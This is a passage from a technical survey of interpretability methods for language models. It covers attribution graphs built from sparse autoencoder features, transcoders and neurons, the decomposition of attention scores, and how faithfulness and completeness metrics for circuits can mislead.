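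With the ADDER rule, the scores are again −1 and −1.5, but here they match the interventions. The score can't distinguish the two gates because both respond to u and m in the same way near the starting point. For the OR gate, both scores are zero, so they miss both connections, as single cuts do.

ReLU causes a similar problem inside the autoencoder. A feature in Pythia-70M's dictionaries fires only when its input exceeds a threshold, and below the threshold its gradient is zero. On "The teacher", many plural features are inactive. Even if the plural subject feature would switch one of them on, that connection scores zero, however strong it is. Swapping the prompts helps, because the plural features are active on "The teachers" and the gradient measures how they respond as the plural signal weakens. In the OR gate, starting from u = 0 and raising it to 1 gives scores of +1 and +1.5, so both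 connections are detected, although restoring either one adds only 0.5.

### Getting gradients through an autoencoder

Backpropagation has to be adjusted to give useful gradients for the features. The software calculates the SAE error as x − x̂, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation x, and then writes the activation as x̂ + (x − x̂). Increasing a feature's strength changes x̂ and changes the error by the opposite amount, so the activation stays the same and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for every feature.

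A stop-gradient fixes this by treating the error as a constant during backpropagation, so a stronger feature changes the activation as it should. Keeping the error at its stored value serves the same purpose during an intervention.

When the error is frozen, gradients can reach earlier layers only through the features, so they lose whatever would have passed through the error. Marks and colleagues solve this with a pass-through gradient. They copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation directly to the original one, so earlier features receive the same gradient as they would in the unmodified model.

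The connection score again uses stop-gradients, on all the nodes between u and d, so that only the direct influence counts. When d is an SAE error, it is a vector, with 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B. Backpropagating from each number separately would take 2,304 backward passes. Marks and colleagues use two instead. The first computes how strongly y depends on each number in d. They then use those values as fixed weights to combine d into a single number, and the second pass backpropagates from that number.

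### Using scores to choose what to test

A high score is a reason to test a connection by intervention, and the short list makes such tests practical. At 100 tests a second, the 3,655 pairs in the 86-node circuit would take less than a minute per prompt. Testing them would expose the exaggerated scores in an AND gate, but it can't recover connections that the filters have already removed. To find out how much the filters missed, a researcher can also test a random sample of rejected connections, and restore some connections as well as cutting them.

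*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how far a graph's predictions are from the actual effects of changing single features in a subject-verb agreement task. The standard graph assumes that an intervention does not change which later features are selected. Among 4,893 interventions that moved the logit difference by at least 0.034, the median prediction error was 0.071 and the mean was 0.146. Both are much larger than the edge threshold of 0.01 that Marks and colleagues used for agreement. The two studies differ in method, and averaging over many prompts would remove some of the error, but there is little reason to trust the ordering of weak connections on a single prompt.

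In the same experiments, one condition gave the later features the exact strengths they had after the intervention but kept the SAE error at its value from before. The median prediction error rose to 0.140, even though nothing about the features was left to estimate. Part of the intervention's effect evidently passes through the SAE error, which is what the dictionary fails to capture, and a graph that freezes this error leaves that part out. The standard graph may do better only because some of its mistakes offset each other. The result comes from one pair of autoencoders and one task, with changes only at the last position of each prompt.

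### Learning connections from data

Gradients describe how a model responds near one prompt. Another approach is to record features on many texts and learn which earlier features predict which later ones. The simplest version fits a linear map from the features before an MLP to the features after it, with a penalty that pushes most of the map's weights to zero.

The results can be easy to interpret. A later feature might be a weighted sum of features for "former", "old" and "young", which makes it roughly an OR. Another might have a positive weight from a feature for "said" and a negative weight from a feature for "said" after a quotation, so it fires on "said" only when no quotation came before. An MLP is not linear, but in Pythia-70M a linear map fits most of the later features almost as well as a small neural network. Many of the exceptions are features that are unusually strong on the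 first few tokens of a text or on its first punctuation mark.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a general method called CircuitLasso. For an earlier location i and a later location j, it finds the matrix A that minimises

‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ Σ|A|

Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the strengths of all the features at the two locations, with one column per text. The first term is the error in predicting the later features from the earlier ones. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly the regression, known as the Lasso, favours sparse solutions. Each nonzero weight becomes a connection from the feature the model computes earlier to the one it computes later. The method needs one forward pass per text to collect the data, but no backward passes through the model and no interventions.

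Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to score connections, and with the integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG. The errors below are averages over 16 synthetic tasks. The times also include a task in which a real model must identify which of two people receives something.

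| Method | True connections missed | False connections added | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 |

CircuitLasso makes about as many errors as EAP-IG in a third of the time. A nonlinear version was slightly more accurate but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Yin and colleagues describe this as efficiency at equal accuracy, which is fair, but all three methods are only modestly accurate. The true circuits contain 3.3 connections on average, so a graph with no connections would make 3.3 errors per task, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-IG. CircuitLasso found none of the true connections in four of the 16 tasks, while EAP-IG found none in one.

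The benchmark also concerns the model's own components. For SAE features, there is no known true circuit to compare with, and the regression is harder. For GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A map between two neighbouring layers has more than a billion possible weights, and each later feature has nearly four times as many candidate causes as there are sentences, so many different sets of weights can fit the data. When several earlier features tend to fire together, the Lasso often keeps one and drops the rest, regardless of which ones the model uses.

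The method also averages each feature over all tokens in a sentence. In "The boys near the teacher have", this mixes the features of "boys" with those of "teacher", so the regression cannot show that information about the plural came from the subject or that attention carried it to the verb.

The last step connects the final layer to linguists' labels of whether each sentence is grammatical, so this part of the circuit is a sparse probe on SAE features. The probe was 72.8% accurate on new sentences. It was still 69.1% accurate when a strong penalty pushed its weights close to zero, presumably because most of the sentences are grammatical. The features at the top of the graph therefore explain only a little of what separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and their link to GPT-2's own behaviour is indirect.

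Yin and colleagues also introduce a test that sets the weights of connections to zero and recalculates the prediction with the regression rather than with GPT-2. This shows how the fitted equations depend on a connection, but not whether GPT-2 depends on it. They say that the weights are not causal effects and treat the method as a fast way to sketch which features may depend on which.

Some of the learned paths look plausible. A concept for words ending in "-self" appears in every layer from 8 to 12, and a broad "-self" feature in layer 10 connects to a feature in layer 11 that covers only "himself". Yin and colleagues also report a connection from a hunger and thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, which they consider spurious. The collection contains sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry", and the two concepts probably occur together often enough for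 one to help predict the other.

They call another path anti-causal because it runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger in layer 9, although people usually get hungry before they eat. This path may not be a mistake, since a model's steps don't have to follow the order of events in the world. The model could well infer from a mention of a meal that somebody was hungry. The regression can't distinguish a real inference from a coincidence of the dataset. An intervention could test this by removing the eating feature in layer 8, holding the other layer-8 features and the SAE error fixed, and measuring whether the hunger feature in layer 9 weakens.

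## Dictionaries that make connections easier to trace

Gradients and regressions both have difficulty tracing connections between features through an MLP. When one SAE describes the residual stream before the MLP and another describes it afterwards, a feature in the first influences a feature in the second through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear response. A newer kind of dictionary avoids this problem by replacing the MLP.

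### How the MLP gets in the way

Suppose feature u writes along the direction v_u and a later feature d reads the stream along the direction r_d. Neuron k of the MLP between them reads along iₖ and writes along oₖ. In a simple MLP, a small increase in u changes the input to d, by way of the neurons, at the rate

Σₖ (r_d·oₖ) gₖ(x) (iₖ·v_u)

The two dot products depend only on the weights. The middle factor, gₖ(x), is the slope of neuron k on the current input. For a ReLU neuron, this slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the slope depends on everything else in the prompt.

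Two neurons are enough to cause trouble. Both receive u plus an amount c from other features. Neuron A switches on when this total exceeds 3, and then adds 2 to d for every further unit. Neuron B switches on above 6 and subtracts 3 for every further unit. With u = 2, the connection from u to d depends on c:

| c, from other features | Neuron A | Neuron B | Change in d per unit of u |
|---|---|---|---|
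| 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 2 | on | off | +2 |
| 5 | on | on | −1 |

The same connection can be absent, positive or negative depending on the context, so its average over many prompts may not describe any of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, but it would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating the later one.

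### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to reproduce what an MLP does. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

TC(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b

Each feature has an input direction eᵢ, which determines when it fires, and an output direction vᵢ, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its strength fᵢ. The numbers cᵢ and the vector b are constants. Training minimises

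‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. An SAE on the MLP's output receives that output and rebuilds it, so it says nothing about how the MLP produced it. A transcoder has to get from input to output by itself.

Now take a feature j in the transcoder of a later layer. The stream x′ that it reads is the sum of everything written earlier, and fᵢvᵢ is one of the terms. Leaving out the rescaling step, the input to feature j is

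eⱼ·x′ + cⱼ = fᵢ(vᵢ·eⱼ) + (what everything else contributes) + cⱼ

The contribution of feature i to feature j at the same token is therefore

fᵢ(x) × (vᵢ·eⱼ)

The strength fᵢ(x) depends on the prompt, while the match between the two directions, vᵢ·eⱼ, is fixed once training ends. If a feature for "boys" has strength 4 and its output direction matches the input direction of a plural-noun feature by 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. On a prompt where its strength is 1, it contributes 0.5.

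With a transcoder, the contributions to a later feature's input add up exactly. But the later feature still has a threshold, so its inputs can act like an AND or OR gate, and removing one can change the feature's strength by a different amount than that input contributed. For example, if feature j has strength 1 and feature i contributes 2 to its input, removing i lowers j's strength by only 1, because a feature's strength cannot fall below zero.

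Attention can also carry a feature's output to another token, as when the plural in "The boys near the teacher" has to reach the end of the phrase. Each attention head has a matrix, W_OV, that turns what it reads at one token into what it writes at another. If the head gives the earlier token an attention weight of A, the contribution is

A × fᵢ × (eⱼᵀ W_OV vᵢ)

Again the last factor is fixed, but A varies with the prompt.

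Changing the training target seems to do little harm. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders damaged next-token prediction no more than SAEs did at a similar sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders.

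### What the weights show without a prompt

Because part of each connection is fixed, a researcher can look for what activates a feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the input direction of one GPT-2 small feature with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The best matches included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames from Poland and its neighbours.

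Connections between features are harder to read from the weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that millions of features share one residual stream, so features that never fire together can still have closely matching directions. They call this interference. Many of the strongest connections they listed for a "say a game name" feature were to features with no clear relation to games.

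They obtained a more sensible list by multiplying each fixed weight by the earlier feature's average strength, where the average counted texts more heavily if the later feature was strong in them. This brings back some of the weaknesses of regression. Some connections with tiny weights ranked near the top because the two features often occur together. The correction also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another rarely fires alongside it.

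Narrowing the domain worked better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that fired on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When each MLP has its own transcoder, a graph can contain many near-copies of one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. A researcher has to follow the whole chain, and one missing feature breaks it.

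A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l becomes

ŷₗ = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ,ₗ

where the sum covers features from all layers up to l, and vᵢ,ₗ is what feature i writes at layer l. All layers train together. On the Copenhagen prompt, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 2.3 connections long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

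*Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that the shorter path in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph may misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the model does this too, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

### Building an attribution graph

The simplest way to use a CLT is to replace all the MLPs with its reconstructions and run the result as a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining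 a particular answer.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the denominators of its normalisation steps, the rescaling that the formulas above leave out.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's reconstruction.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction as a fixed error node.
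4. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values.

The local model reproduces the original model's output exactly on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The connection from a source s to a target t is

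A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t that run through the residual stream and attention heads without passing through another feature. As with the connection score of Marks and colleagues, one backward pass from t covers all earlier nodes, here with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators. Apart from constants, the connections into a feature sum to its input.

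A transformer has three main sources of non-linearity: the MLP neurons, the attention patterns and the normalisation. The CLT replaces the neurons. Freezing the other two leaves the features' thresholds as the only non-linearity, so the gradient between features is exact.

The graph is exact for the local model, but that model may respond differently from the original when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the effects one layer later. The effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long path in the graph is less reliable than a single connection between nearby layers.

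Error nodes leave a second gap because they influence later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the origin of the refusal could not be traced. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features. If the model answers a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features, those features don't appear.

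### Comparing transcoders

One measure of a dictionary is its replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. On an example prompt from *Circuit Tracing*, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. In a joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs generally did better on GPT-2 at an equal number of parameters, but described the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

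The number of active features also affects the score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four architectures on 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, letting the number vary between layers gave a replacement score 0.04 higher than fixing it for each layer. JumpReLU, another architecture, came second despite having the worst reconstruction error. It used 452 active features per token, which provided more paths for influence to travel around the error nodes.

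A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not always give a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a linear shortcut from the MLP's input to its output reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve the score either.

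A dictionary can also score well while giving a misleading picture of the computation. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the relations between values.

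### What frozen attention hides

When attention is frozen, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, when a prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and its next sentence stops after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

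Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed when they tested the graphs, so neither the graphs nor the tests capture effects that work by redirecting attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention scores into features as well. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens, one looking for information (the query) and one offering it (the key). Before the scores become weights, each is a product of the two residual streams with a matrix W_QK between them. Writing both streams as sums of SAE features gives

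score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(query) fⱼ(key) (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for constants and SAE errors

If a query feature has strength 3, a key feature has strength 2 and the matrix gives the pair a weight of 0.4, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the attention score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 such pairs to rank for one head.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given connection. The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in neighbouring layers, so that each connection passes through at most one head at a time. Each head's share then depends on the two features' strengths, how well they match through the head's W_OV matrix, and the attention weight.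 But this puts the MLP back between features, so connections through it hold only locally. They accepted this because the alternative, keeping the transcoders and adding dictionaries for the attention outputs, accumulated too much error across layers.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads favoured names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. To get this result, they had to change 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that some of those other heads normally compensate for the change.

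For the multiple-choice question, the attention heads matched features on the last token with "correct answer" features on the correct option, and interventions supported this account. The source of the "correct answer" features remained unclear because error nodes blocked the path to it.

Naming the features on a path is not always enough to explain an answer, as another case shows. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, similar, rather generic features on "banana" feed into the judgement, but different heads carry the connection. One group attends when the colour fits the object, and another when it doesn't. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no.

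The decomposition explains a token's attention score but not its final attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token may receive more attention because something lowered those other scores, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues left the role of word order in the "Sally" example for later work.

Other work simplifies attention itself. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few interpretable components in the joint space of queries and keys, which avoids ranking thousands of feature pairs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with a sparse dictionary called Lorsa. Combined with transcoders, Lorsa gave a clear graph of how a two-layer model repeats an earlier sequence,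 but the model was too small to show much else.

The model itself can also be trained to use less attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the modified model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it explains the modified model, and the original may work differently.

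### Training for fewer connections

Ordinary training limits how many features are active at once, but not how many earlier features each one depends on. A feature can receive a small amount from hundreds of others, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect. Sparsely connected transcoders address this by giving every possible connection a switch and training with a penalty that pushes most switches towards off. Two features are then either always connected or never connected, so researchers don't need to choose a threshold afterwards. Connections between features that never fire together should disappear, although inhibitory connections can stay.

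The evidence so far comes from an early trial on Pythia-70M, which used CLTs for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. In the run examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections, far more than a person can easily read. Many features and connections looked interpretable, but reconstruction was poor and a large share of the features never fired. Features that never fired were also common in the ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, so restricting the connections was probably not the main cause. The researcher doubted that the result revealed much more than the largest weights between ordinary SAE features would.

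Two further problems may be harder to fix. First, there are so many possible connections that scoring them is already difficult, and giving each one a switch also takes a lot of memory. Second, dictionaries split broad concepts into narrow ones, so a later feature that depends on "animal" may have to connect to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others. The method also doesn't explain attention patterns, because it copies them from the original model.

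### Using ordinary neurons

Linear connections don't strictly require a transcoder. An MLP's own neurons also read from the residual stream and write back to it, so once attention and normalisation are frozen, the direct connection from a neuron in one layer to the inputs of a neuron in a later layer is linear. An MLP makes connections non-linear only when the graph's nodes are on either side of it. The argument for training a dictionary therefore depends on the belief that neurons are too numerous and too mixed in meaning to make a readable graph.

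Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. They instead used the values inside the MLP, just before the final matrix mixes them, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

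They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes the non-linear parts of the model during a single backward pass. For example, a common activation function computes x·σ(x), and RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. Where the MLP multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient so that the product is not counted twice. The tests used the unmodified model. Setting all but about 200 neurons to their averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while setting just those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size.

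The result is weaker for connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the preference. The circuit is sparse in neurons but has too many connections for anyone to read. As the paper defines it, the test also ablates neurons, removing those that have lost all their incoming or outgoing connections. Because it does not cut connections individually, it provides little evidence about whether any particular one is real. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 by hand.

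*Circuit Tracing* had reached the opposite conclusion, that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on every measure. It kept only neurons above a certain strength, without further adjustment. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced the neurons' poor result on Gemma-3-4B, then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, although the MLP outputs were still reconstructed less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore matter little to the model's behaviour.

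Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activity. These features were also the most reproducible. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared when training started from a different random seed, which is close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative values count separately. In one layer they examined, the neuron-like features accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's and the MLP's responses to small changes.

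This last test covers only small changes, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did remove features in one case study, on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. It is unclear whether the same holds for other behaviours, because their general comparison did not use interventions. Transcoders also do some things better than neurons. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. When Gemma-3-4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and transcoder features combined a few neurons into a cleaner "red". Neuron-like features are also much rarer in early layers. For CLTs, the more a feature used its outputs to later layers, the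 less it resembled any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign, based on two small CLTs, that these cross-layer connections may not match the model's own.

Neurons are therefore a sensible starting point for a model that has no transcoders yet, especially for behaviour that depends on its later layers. The case for using a trained dictionary is stronger when the explanation needs narrow concepts or early layers, and its features are more trustworthy if they reappear when training is repeated.

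| Units in the graph | What has to be trained | How a connection is computed | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | A dictionary at each chosen location | A gradient on one prompt, checked by intervention | How the connection behaves on other prompts; SAE errors |
| Per-layer transcoder features | A sparse stand-in for each MLP | Strength times the match between output and input directions, with attention frozen | Attention patterns; error nodes; chains of near-copies are hard to follow |
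| Cross-layer transcoder features | Stand-ins for all the MLPs, trained together | The same, adding up what the earlier feature writes at each layer in between | Attention patterns; error nodes; steps the model may repeat over several layers |
| Sparsely connected features | Transcoders with a switch for each connection | Strength times a fixed weight, if the switch is on | Attention patterns; large reconstruction errors |
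| SAE features with attention scores split up | An SAE on the residual stream at every layer | Gradients between neighbouring layers, divided among heads; feature pairs for each attention score | MLP steps beyond the current prompt; competition between tokens; SAE errors |
| MLP neurons | Nothing | One backward pass per target, with the non-linear parts frozen | Attention patterns; neurons with mixed meanings; narrow concepts |

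## Cutting the graph down and measuring what it still explains

An attribution graph starts out too large to read, whichever units it uses. Even on a short prompt, a graph of cross-layer transcoder features can have millions of connections. Researchers therefore keep only the part that seems to matter most, and must then check how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

### Pruning an attribution graph

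Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output along all possible paths. They drop the signs of the connections and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled connections. If a "boys" feature supplies half of the input to a plural feature, and the plural feature supplies 40% of the input to "have", the path from "boys" to "have" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the rescaled connections in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other is

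B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two connections, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Pruning removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

To measure the loss, they calculate what share of the input to the important nodes still comes from nodes in the graph. The rest comes from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

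| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

These shares are computed from the graph alone, so they don't show whether the model depends on the remaining nodes. Because the signs are dropped, a positive and a negative input can also both count as strong influences even if they cancel each other out. A more direct test is to ablate parts of the model and measure the output.

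### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues test a circuit by keeping its nodes and setting everything else to average values. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is an average over test prompts of the output measure y, here defined so that a positive value favours the correct verb.

- m(M) is the average for the full, unmodified model M.
- m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit has its average value.
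- m(∅) is the average for the empty circuit, when every node has its average value.

Marks and colleagues calculate a node's average separately for each token position. When all nodes are set to their averages, the model still has information about the type of sentence, but nothing specific to the prompt. Subtracting m(∅) excludes what the model can do in that state from the circuit's score.

Suppose the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit 2. The circuit's faithfulness is (2 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.6, so it preserves 60% of the performance that depends on the particular prompt.

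Completeness reverses the test. The researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, written M∖C:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the model scores 0.75 without the circuit, completeness is (0.75 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.1. Lower completeness is better, despite the name. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Faithfulness and completeness are sensitive to different omissions. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, as in an OR gate, a circuit containing only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because the other route still works when the circuit is ablated. If the answer needs both routes, as in an AND gate, a circuit containing only one has a faithfulness of 0. Its completeness is also 0, the ideal score, because ablating either route destroys the performance.

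### How many nodes a circuit needs

Marks and colleagues varied the node threshold to produce subject-verb agreement circuits of different sizes, then scored them on prompt pairs they had not used to find the circuits.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
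| Feature-circuit nodes to ablate to eliminate the performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

The advantage of feature circuits over neuron circuits is smaller than it looks. Arora and colleagues showed that it largely depends on reading the neurons at the MLP's output rather than inside it. The feature circuits also include SAE errors, and each error counts as one node although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also scored the circuits without errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach.

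Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early layers mostly process particular words, and the test sentences use different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. Mistakes in that part of a circuit therefore don't lower its score.

The circuits that people read are smaller than those in the table. For agreement across a relative clause, the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M and a 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B both had a faithfulness of 0.21, so understanding every node in either circuit explains only about a fifth of the performance.

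### When the score misleads

Faithfulness can exceed 1, although it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) measures it on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation before correcting it. A feature circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 0.20, while a circuit for another type scored 3.48. The second circuit produced a much larger preference than the full model, presumably because it left out features that normally reduce that preference. Its high score therefore suggests that the circuit is incomplete.

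The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. For example, the empty circuit might score 0 on two prompts. On the first, the model scores 4 and the circuit scores 2, so the ratio of circuit to model is 0.5. On the second, the model has low confidence and scores 0.2, while the circuit scores 1, so the ratio is 5. The average of the two ratios is 2.75, but averaging the scores first, as Marks and colleagues do, gives 1.5 / 2.1 = 0.71.

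This problem appeared when other researchers repeated the agreement test on Gemma-2-2B and calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. The average fell to 0.53 when they kept only the prompts on which the model scored the correct verb well above the incorrect one, about a third of the total. Few of these prompts had scores near 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the others. This result doesn't directly contradict the original figures, because the researchers selected nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients.

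The replacement values also affect the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit of attention heads that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Anna gave the keys to" with "Tom". When the researchers ablated heads, the circuit scored lower with replacement values from other prompts than with averages. It scored higher when they averaged over more prompts.

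Using averages can be a harder test than patching. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits, while averages produced more complete ones. Even so, these circuits were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs wherever the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the experiments used the same prompts, replacement values and output measure.

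### What the SAE errors contribute

Because removing residual-stream errors does so much damage, the researchers who repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B investigated what these errors contain. They used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", and only prompts on which the model was confident. When they ablated the errors at the last token before the verb in every layer except the final two, faithfulness fell to 0.13.

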